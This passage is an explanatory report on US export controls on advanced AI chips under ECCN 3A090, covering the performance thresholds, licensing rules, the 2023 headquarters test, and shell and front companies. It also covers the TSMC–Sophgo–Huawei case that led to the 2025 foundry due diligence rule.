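# Shell Companies and the Enforcement of US Export Controls on AI Chips under ECCN 3A090

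## What ECCN 3A090 controls and how export licensing works

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Data centers use thousands of these chips to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia sells most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and it lists the chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. Some buyers who were unlikely to get a license have obtained the chips anyway by ordering through companies in third countries that hid the real customer. This is a form of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the one that the exporter declared or the rules permit.

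The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the authority to administer the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover much more than chips. Understanding how a hidden buyer gets around these rules requires knowing what ECCN 3A090 covers, who needs a license, how far the rules reach outside the United States, and what a seller must know to be held legally responsible.

### Why the United States restricts these chips, and who objects

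The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) justified the controls by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers help countries develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these, and that China wants the chips so that it can surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to these dangers.

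BIS also aims to avoid undercutting American technology companies, and this sometimes conflicts with its other aim. In January 2026, it made it easier to get licenses to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to buyers in China, citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

Chip sellers and other companies objected early. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its October 2022 rule. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rules, but it did simplify the text of 3A090. It said it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American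 companies. It told those who wanted more time before rules took effect that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

The Chinese government argues that the US government stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. It filed a complaint against the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

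### What the entry covers

Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item and has a code, such as 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* explains how to read these codes. The list has ten categories, each with five groups. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment, assemblies and components, and the last three digits identify the entry within that group.

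Whether a processor falls under 3A090 depends on two measurements. Total processing performance (TPP) measures raw computing power. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the logic parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds as follows.

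| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The rule includes density thresholds because a buyer who cannot get one large chip might link several small ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it falls under 3A090.a with the most powerful processors. If the same computing power is spread over 800 square millimeters, the density drops to 2.5 and the chip falls outside both paragraphs. A buyer could still link many of these larger chips, but would need far more silicon and probably more electricity for the same work.

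The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. By industry convention each one counts as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. In practice, then, one can take the speed printed on a manufacturer's data sheet and multiply it by the number of bits. BIS's own example is a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Either way the TPP is exactly 4,800.

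Nvidia's H100, in the version for large servers, shows how far the leading chips exceed that line. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and BIS does not count it. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion. The calculation is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 3.3 times the threshold of 3A090.a. (At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast and the answer comes out the same. Where the answers differ, the highest one counts.) The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4, also far over the line. The H200 pairs the same processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP is therefore the same.

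ECCN 3A090 does not cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, so most consumer graphics cards are exempt.

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to a processor and feeds it data quickly. The control applies to standalone memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, as in the H200, the whole package counts as a processor.

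Data centers mostly buy complete servers, so a control on bare chips would be easy to avoid. Entry 4A090 therefore covers computers and computer parts that contain 3A090 chips. Some equipment already belongs to another entry for a different reason, often because it encrypts data. BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries in 2023 to cover such equipment when it contains these chips. A server that falls under the encryption entry 5A002 and also holds 3A090 processors is classified as 5A002.z, and the chip controls still apply to it.

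### From the entry to a license

License requirements are separate from an item's classification. An H100 may need a license for export to one country but not to another, and BIS can change these requirements without changing the technical thresholds. In January 2025, under what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it required a license to export 3A090.a chips to any country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, but the H100 remained classified under 3A090.a throughout.

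The EAR sort countries into groups. The important one here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules add it by name. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the earlier license requirements for D:5 and for Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS based on national security and missile technology concerns. The rule also added five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

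Under the headquarters test, in force since November 2023, a company also needs a license, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restates this rule.

Some shipments that would otherwise need a license can go under a license exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. The difference between paragraphs .a and .b matters most here, because a data center chip can qualify for the exception called Notified Advanced Computing only if it falls under 3A090.b. Exporters of data center chips under 3A090.a generally have to apply for a license.

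BIS and other agencies then review the application under a policy that BIS has published in advance. Under a presumption of denial they start from refusal, and few exporters will think the attempt worthwhile. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for users in China and Macau. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must meet several conditions:

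- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The recipient must screen its own customers.
- The applicant must list any remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

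The January 2026 change applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. An application to sell an H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a worse chance of buying the chips openly through a foreign subsidiary than of buying them in China.

In a license application, the exporter also tells the government the customer's name, the intended use and sometimes who the customer's own customers are before anything ships. A buyer who appears to need no license avoids that review. The exporter still files shipment data electronically with customs, but the filing can only be as accurate as what the exporter has learned about the buyer.

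### Reexports, transfers and chips made abroad

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or use of an item within a single foreign country. A buyer could otherwise take delivery in Singapore and then send the chips to Shanghai without a license. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys a rack of servers and later sells it to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a license, even though the servers never leave the country.

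Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a chip can get to its user without ever entering the United States. The EAR still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every plant that can make an advanced AI chip meets that description. As Morrison Foerster note, the version of the rule for advanced chips applies whatever country the chip is going to, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip that is subject to the EAR does not automatically need a license, but any license requirement stays with the chip through every resale.

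BIS long treated remote use of a chip differently from its export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not apply to supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time abroad on chips that it could not have bought without a license, until the November 2026 rule limited this access.

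### What a seller has to know, and the penalties

A license requirement based on destination applies regardless of what the exporter believes about the customer. Other parts of the EAR depend on what the exporter knows. For example, the November 2026 rule on data centers applies when a seller has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a Chinese company on a large scale. The EAR also prohibit anyone from selling, shipping or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

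"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the definition reproduced on NYU's compliance blog. An investigator can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or, according to the rest of the definition in a GW Thompson Law commentary, from willful avoidance of facts. A salesperson who suspects that the buyer is fronting for someone in China and deliberately does not ask may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense. BIS publishes lists of red flags, which are signs of possible diversion that oblige a seller to inquire before shipping.

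The standard has been in the EAR since 1996, but its limits are debatable. GW Thompson Law discusses a case in which an outside source sent an exporter a warning. The charging letter did not address whether the exporter had read it, and the firm doubts that an unread warning is enough to prove that a company knew its conduct was illegal. This is a practical worry for chip sellers, since a large distributor probably receives more warnings, of very uneven quality, than its staff can follow up.

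BIS has nonetheless begun to rely on the wider meaning. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software that had sold to China. The company pleaded guilty in a Justice Department case and settled separately with BIS, and the settlement depended on what the company had reason to know. A $5.8 million settlement with another exporter followed in August.

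The Export Control Reform Act provides for criminal and civil penalties. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation and carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A civil penalty does not require willfulness and can reach $374,474 per violation (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value will nearly always be the greater amount. An unlicensed shipment worth $50 million, for example, exposes the seller to a civil penalty of up to $100 million. BIS can also bar a company or person from taking part in exports of American goods, which could well put a distributor of Nvidia servers out of business.

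### Subsidiaries, shell companies and front companies

A subsidiary is a company that another company owns or controls. If a Chinese internet company sets up a firm in Singapore, hires engineers there and runs a data center for customers in the region, the Singapore firm is its subsidiary. This arrangement is legal and common among multinational companies. The subsidiary may buy ordinary goods freely and may apply for a license to buy 3A090 chips, but it breaks the rules if it takes the chips without one.

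A shell company has little or no business of its own. An example would be a firm registered in Kuala Lumpur three weeks ago, with a rented mailing address and no employees, that orders 200 AI servers. Shell companies are not illegal in themselves, and people use them to hold a patent or a building, or to prepare a merger. They also make it easy to hide who owns or controls a purchase, because the company has no staff, premises or trading history that a seller could check against the buyer's story.

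A front company buys in its own name for a customer it does not disclose. It may be a shell or a real business. For example, an electronics distributor in Thailand with a warehouse and ten years of honest trade might order servers, tell the manufacturer that they are for its own data center, and forward them to a buyer in China who has paid in advance. A check of the distributor's premises and accounts might well find nothing wrong, since most of its business is real.

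Such a purchase is unlawful if someone ships the item without a required license, misrepresents the end user (the party that finally receives and uses the item), or helps someone else do either. The EAR apply to foreign buyers and middlemen as well as American sellers. However, the seller usually starts with little more than a purchase order from a company outside China, and that order can look the same whether it comes from an independent business, a Chinese company's subsidiary, a shell or a front.

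## 2022 and 2023: the license requirement is extended to Chinese-owned companies abroad

In early 2023, the chip rules did not require a license to sell AI servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, even if it was the subsidiary of a Chinese company, so sellers had little legal reason to find out whether a buyer there had a Chinese parent. On November 17, 2023, BIS began to require licenses for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they took delivery.

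### October 2022: a control on shipments to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later.

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. This measure is nearly the same as today's TPP. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding memory, at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The data rate matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

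The license requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR, applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers "to or within" China, regardless of who owned the buyer. A Chinese company could buy the chips for a data center in Singapore without a license under this provision, but an American company needed one for a data center in Shanghai and faced a presumption of denial. The requirement did not cover Macau at first, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* warn exporters to look out for red flags when shipping there. BIS had added Macau by the time it rewrote the rule a year later.

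Other parts of the rule also depended on location. BIS restricted a wide range of goods for use in supercomputers, but only if the supercomputer was in China or on its way there. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. The new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips similarly brought a chip made in Taiwan under the EAR only if there was knowledge that the chip, or a product containing it, was going to China. That rule did not apply if a Taiwanese factory shipped chips straight to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

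The main exception was for companies on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign parties that need a license because of their conduct. BIS tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including the supercomputer maker Sugon, a Beijing unit of the AI company SenseTime and several national supercomputing centers. A sale of controlled goods in any country needed a license if one of these organizations was a party to it. But most of China's large internet companies, which were the most likely to want thousands of AI chips abroad, were not on the list.

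BIS already used the location of a company's headquarters for other purposes. It required a license to send certain chip-making technology out of China if a company headquartered there had developed it. It also temporarily allowed companies not headquartered in China or certain other countries to keep assembling and testing the chips in China for customers elsewhere, provided the shipper recorded where the recipient had its headquarters. So BIS could have written a similar condition for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2022. Perhaps it didn't because it assumed that Chinese companies would mostly want the chips in China.

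BIS expected the new chip controls to bring in 1,600 more license applications a year, but in 2023 it reported that fewer than that had arrived in the first year. It did not give a reason. The shortfall may be because most applicants could expect a refusal and some could buy lawfully through a subsidiary.

### Why BIS rewrote the thresholds

Within months of the 2022 rule, Nvidia was selling two new chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They were versions of its A100 and H100 with a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, which put them below the limit, and with the same computing power for AI work. The A800 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score was

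312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is above 4,800. It needed no license because a chip had to reach both limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not name these chips when it explained the 2023 rule. It wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already under control. The new version of 3A090 has no limit on the data rate, so the A800 falls under paragraph .a on its computing power alone. (Oddly, BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the data rate as a criterion. The entry itself contains no such criterion, so the reply is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

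BIS also replaced the old calculation with the TPP formula, after commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The same rule introduced the performance density thresholds.

Paragraph .b, also new, covers weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters may send data center chips in this paragraph to China under the license exception Notified Advanced Computing if they notify BIS at least 25 days in advance and BIS does not object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 license applications from the changes in the 2023 rule.

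### What BIS had learned about purchases abroad

BIS published the 2023 rule on October 25, with a preamble that sorts the public comments into 78 topics. All the comments concern the 2022 rule rather than the headquarters test, but several commenters anticipated the problem. One expected that Chinese developers would face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI and might explore every viable way to get the chips. Another argued that the government needed fewer additional controls because large companies had sophisticated compliance programs. BIS replied that these programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". This seems right for subsidiaries. In 2022 even an excellent compliance department would have approved a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, because the sale was lawful.

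The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described two problems. The first was diversion through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. The second was that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China with them. BIS cited "credible open source reporting" for the second problem, but did not name a company or estimate how many chips were involved.

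Sending the chips on to China without a license was already illegal but hard to detect, so BIS required licenses for more countries, which lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave. But a subsidiary that bought chips and kept them in Malaysia broke no rule, and BIS could stop it only by changing the rules.

BIS explained these changes in terms of foreign subsidiaries, transshipment, diversion and circumvention, and did not use the term "shell company". It did not define the term either. The 2023 rule's only change to the EAR's general list of definitions concerned an unrelated phrase, "specially designed". The subsidiaries that BIS had in mind were not necessarily shells, since they could have staff and offices and use their parent's name.

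The requirement covers every company headquartered in China, although most of them sell things like online shopping and video. BIS justified this by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It said the policy had made it much harder for both the government and sellers to identify transactions that would serve only civil purposes. Commenters had objected to the breadth of the 2022 controls, and one warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it alienated allies and restricted sales of consumer technology worldwide.

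A test based on headquarters blocks a great deal of ordinary business for little gain if sellers can tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones. If they cannot, it is hard to see why a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia should be treated more leniently than one in China, since the company can send a trained AI model home over the internet. BIS took the second view, writing that the new requirement would keep Chinese companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training their models.

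### Which text changed

BIS changed the ECCN entry and the license requirements. It put the headquarters test in a separate part of the EAR and extended the rule on foreign-made chips to match.

| Provision | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips listed in ECCN 3A090 | Score of 4,800 or more and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more | Paragraphs .a and .b, based on TPP and performance density |
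| License by destination: § 742.6(a)(6) and the license table in 3A090 | China (later also Macau) | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| License by recipient: § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | None | In all other countries, recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
| Foreign-made chips: § 734.9(h) | Chips going to China | Chips going to the countries in the second row or, anywhere in the world, to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |

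The wider list of countries added Vietnam, which is in Group D:1, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are in D:4. Groups A:5 and A:6 consist of allies and other partners. Shipments to Israel remained exempt because it is in A:6 as well as D:4. For countries other than Macau and those in D:5, BIS generally reviews applications under a presumption of approval. The purpose is to let BIS see sales before they happen.

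However, BIS had drawn up these three country groups for other purposes, and they are only a rough guide to where someone might divert AI chips. None of them included Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which are all convenient places to ship electronics to China from.

A seller who reads only the entry for 3A090 will not find the headquarters test. The entry's license table lists countries, and the test is in part 744, which contains controls on particular uses and users and applies in addition to the table. BIS has made the chips easier to identify, however, by requiring exporters to put the classification on the commercial invoice, including whether a chip belongs to 3A090.a or .b, so that a foreign company that later resells the chip knows how it is classified.

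### How the headquarters test works

Under § 744.23(a)(3)(i), a seller needs a license to send the chips, or computers containing them, to any country outside the three groups if the items are for a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company does. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. The requirement applies even in close American allies such as Germany and Japan, and it covers resales within a country as well as shipments across borders.

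Exports to countries in D:1 or D:4 already need a license whoever the buyer is, but a Chinese parent affects the outcome of the application. An independent Vietnamese company can expect approval, while a Chinese company's Vietnamese subsidiary faces a presumption of denial.

On paper, the 2023 rule also covered front companies, because the license requirement depends on which company the chips are for, even if another company orders them. If a Malaysian distributor buys servers for a firm in Shenzhen, the purchase needs a license. BIS took the same approach to chips made abroad. Under a note to the foreign direct product rule, the rule applies when the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user is a company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there.

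The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the headquarters test, unlike a requirement based on destination, applies when the seller has "knowledge" at the time of shipment that the chips are destined for such a company. The EAR define "knowledge" broadly, but a seller thoroughly deceived by a front company may still not have violated this provision.

BIS had already partly explained how much checking a seller must do under the existing supercomputer control, which is also in § 744.23. It expected exporters to use all the information they receive in the normal course of business to decide whether to investigate further. It encouraged them to collect statements from customers about the end use but did not expect one from every computer user in China. Appropriate checks included reviewing public information, market data and the capabilities of the goods. The same standard presumably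 applies to the headquarters test. BIS also added five red flags to its guidance, though they mostly concern supercomputers and chip factories.

Chinese companies still had some lawful options. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary could buy the chips for a data center there. Chinese subsidiaries abroad could also buy the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b under the license exception. The text of the exception is a little unclear on whether the exporter has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of these sales, but BIS later said in a set of FAQs that it does.

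Chinese users had a more important option, renting the chips, which the headquarters test did not prevent. One commenter had warned that they could pay a cloud provider for access to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and move their work there. BIS answered that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It asked cloud providers how they would identify a customer developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities.

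### The same server under both rules

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou owns a subsidiary in Malaysia. The subsidiary orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s, from an American manufacturer for a data center in Johor. Neither company is on the Entity List, and the servers will stay in Malaysia.

The 2022 rule covers the servers because the H100 has a score of 15,832 and a data rate of 900 gigabytes per second, well above both limits. However, the chip rules require no license because the servers are going to Malaysia, not China, even if the order names the subsidiary's parent. The manufacturer would need a license only if it knew that the servers were going on to Hangzhou.

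Under the 2023 rule, the servers are still controlled, and shipping them to Malaysia still does not by itself require a license. An independent Malaysian company could place the same order and receive them without one. But the manufacturer now needs a license under § 744.23(a)(3)(i) to supply the subsidiary, because it knows that the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The subsidiary could not avoid the requirement by buying from a Malaysian reseller, since an in-country transfer also needs a license.

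The two rules differ even more if a Taiwanese manufacturer builds the servers and ships them directly to Johor. In 2022, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips did not apply to servers staying in Malaysia, so the sale could well have been outside the EAR. From November 2023, the rule applies because of who the customer is, and the manufacturer needs a US license.

The table below shows the results for different buyers of these servers. For the hidden buyer in the last row, it shows what the law requires, whether or not the seller finds out.

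| Buyer | October 2022 rule | From November 17, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, for use in China | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| Its subsidiary in Malaysia | No license | License, presumption of denial |
| Its subsidiary in Vietnam | No license | License, presumption of denial |
| Independent company in Vietnam | No license | License, presumption of approval |
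| Independent company in Malaysia | No license | No license |
| Malaysian front company, for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia | No license | License, presumption of denial |

The front company in the last row might belong to a Malaysian businessman who registers it in his own name, orders the 100 servers and hands them to the Hangzhou company when they arrive in Johor.

Before November 2023, the Hangzhou company had no reason to conceal its identity unless it wanted the servers in China, because it could buy openly through its subsidiary. The headquarters test required a license for those purchases. This made the buyer's identity much more important than it had been under the 2022 rule, and it gave Chinese companies a new motive to hide who they were even when the chips would never leave Malaysia. The test was still not a mistake, since many large companies will not break the law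 to obtain chips, and those companies would otherwise buy the most.

### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" leave open

The 2023 rule defines neither term. The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest in its reply to a commenter, where it wrote that "headquartered" includes parent entities. It then asked the public to comment on the definition and on whether companies could get the information needed to assess a foreign buyer, even though the requirement was due to take effect in less than a month.

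"Headquartered" probably does not mean "incorporated". Many large Chinese companies are incorporated outside China for financial reasons. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its main offices in Hangzhou, so a test based on registration would miss it. But a headquarters is harder to verify than a registration, and companies can move it. If a Chinese startup opens a head office in Singapore and its chief executive moves there, but most of its engineers stay in Beijing, a seller could reasonably argue that either city is its headquarters.

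The term "ultimate parent company" is easy to apply when a Chinese company owns all the shares of a subsidiary. It is much less clear for a joint venture split equally between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one, or for a company in which the Chinese side owns 30 percent but appoints the managers. The rule gives no percentage. A commenter on the 2022 rule had already asked what happens when a company on the Entity List is merely a shareholder in one of the parties to a sale. BIS replied that the answer would depend on the facts, and that the listed company would count as a party if the goods were ultimately for its use. In September 2025, BIS did adopt a test based on ownership shares, but for companies connected to the Entity List and other lists of restricted parties.

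If a businesswoman in Shenzhen personally owns a firm in Kuala Lumpur and runs it through a local manager, the firm has no parent company. On a literal reading it passes the test, unless one can argue that its real headquarters is wherever she makes the decisions. The opposite problem arises when an American company owns a Chinese company that owns a Malaysian one. The ultimate parent is American, which suggests that no license is needed, but the remark that "headquartered" includes parent entities might mean that one is, because the Chinese company is also a parent.

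Later guidance has focused on how to investigate a customer. Among other checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommended that sellers find out when a new customer was incorporated, citing a date after October 2022 as an example of a warning sign, and trace its ownership to see where the parties and their ultimate parents are headquartered. These checks help with a newly registered shell, but they do not settle what to do about the joint venture or the startup in Singapore.

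In 2025, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the question arose whether the test was still in force. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dated the requirement to November 17, 2023 and confirmed that it still applied. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published two and a half weeks later, confirmed that the guidance covers servers and other products containing 3A090.a chips as well as the chips themselves. When a buyer's ownership structure is complicated, a cautious seller can still ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license, but it may lose the order to a competitor that interprets the test more leniently.

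## January 2025: chip factories must vet the companies that order chips

The 2023 headquarters test was written for sellers who know how powerful a chip is and have to find out who is buying it. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know either of these things. It relies on the customer to describe the chip, so a customer who understates the performance can get a controlled chip without anyone applying for a license. BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 to address this, three months after researchers found a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in an AI processor sold by Huawei.

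### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei, an electronics company in Shenzhen, is on the Entity List, and since 2020 foreign factories that use American technology have needed a license to supply it. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024).

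The Commerce Department began investigating TSMC's orders from Sophgo, a chip design company in China. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal (2025), that Sophgo's chip matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* had raised a possible innocent explanation, that TSMC made the chips before the restrictions took effect, but the Sophgo orders under investigation were more recent.

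In the same report, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. These are dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a processor, and some Huawei processors contain two, so the number of finished processors would be lower. A letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024 and, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

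Huawei denied dealing with TSMC, and Sophgo denied any connection to Huawei in a statement on its website. However, industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) said that Huawei had used firms like Sophgo to order chips for it. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. TSMC may well have believed its denial if it thought the chips were for Sophgo. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the matching design, unless someone else passed the chips on to Huawei.

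TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometers or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reports that TSMC later cut ties with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation.

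TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters' sources. They based that figure on the maximum of twice the value of the transactions, which fits the estimate of $500 million in wafers. But there is no public record that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed the penalty. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the Applied Materials penalty, from February 2026, as the second-highest in the agency's history. BIS had already fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so it cannot have fined TSMC $1 billion by then. In August 2026, the committee chairman still called the TSMC penalty "potential".

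Sophgo was openly a Chinese company. If its chip met the thresholds of 3A090, TSMC needed a license to ship it to China, even if TSMC did not know that Huawei was involved. Heim similarly said that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China. The order probably went through because TSMC accepted a description of the chip that put it outside the controls.

### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

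A chip designer sends the foundry a design file. The foundry makes many copies of the design on a silicon wafer, which it or another company cuts into dies. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a protective package, often with memory, and tests the result. The designer may hire a packaging company that the foundry has never dealt with.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why this makes it hard for a foundry to check a customer's claims. A contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even with the file, the foundry would have difficulty working out how fast the finished chip will be. The foundry also may not know what the packaging company will do with the dies.

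In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product as a red flag if it would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds of 3A090. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which a foundry can verify by itself or with the packaging company.

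BIS also wrote that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through "intermediaries and/or shell companies" and that a customer's own statement about a chip was no longer enough.

Some of the warning signs in Sophgo's case required no technical analysis. Tom's Hardware points out that a die with tens of billions of transistors is expensive to develop, and that this one came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. A careful salesperson might have asked who was paying for the die's development.

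### The presumption in Note 1

BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. Its central provision, Note 1 to 3A090.a, applies to foundries and packaging companies, which the EAR call "front-end fabricators" and "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" (OSAT) companies. When one of these companies wants to ship an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centers.

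Under the rule, a logic chip, which processes data rather than storing it, counts as advanced if the foundry makes it with a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. This includes the main processors of most recent smartphones, so the presumption covers many harmless products.

The part about data centers prevents a foundry from relying on the exemption for less powerful chips with other uses. Otherwise, a customer could say its chip was for cars or cameras, and the foundry would have little way of checking.

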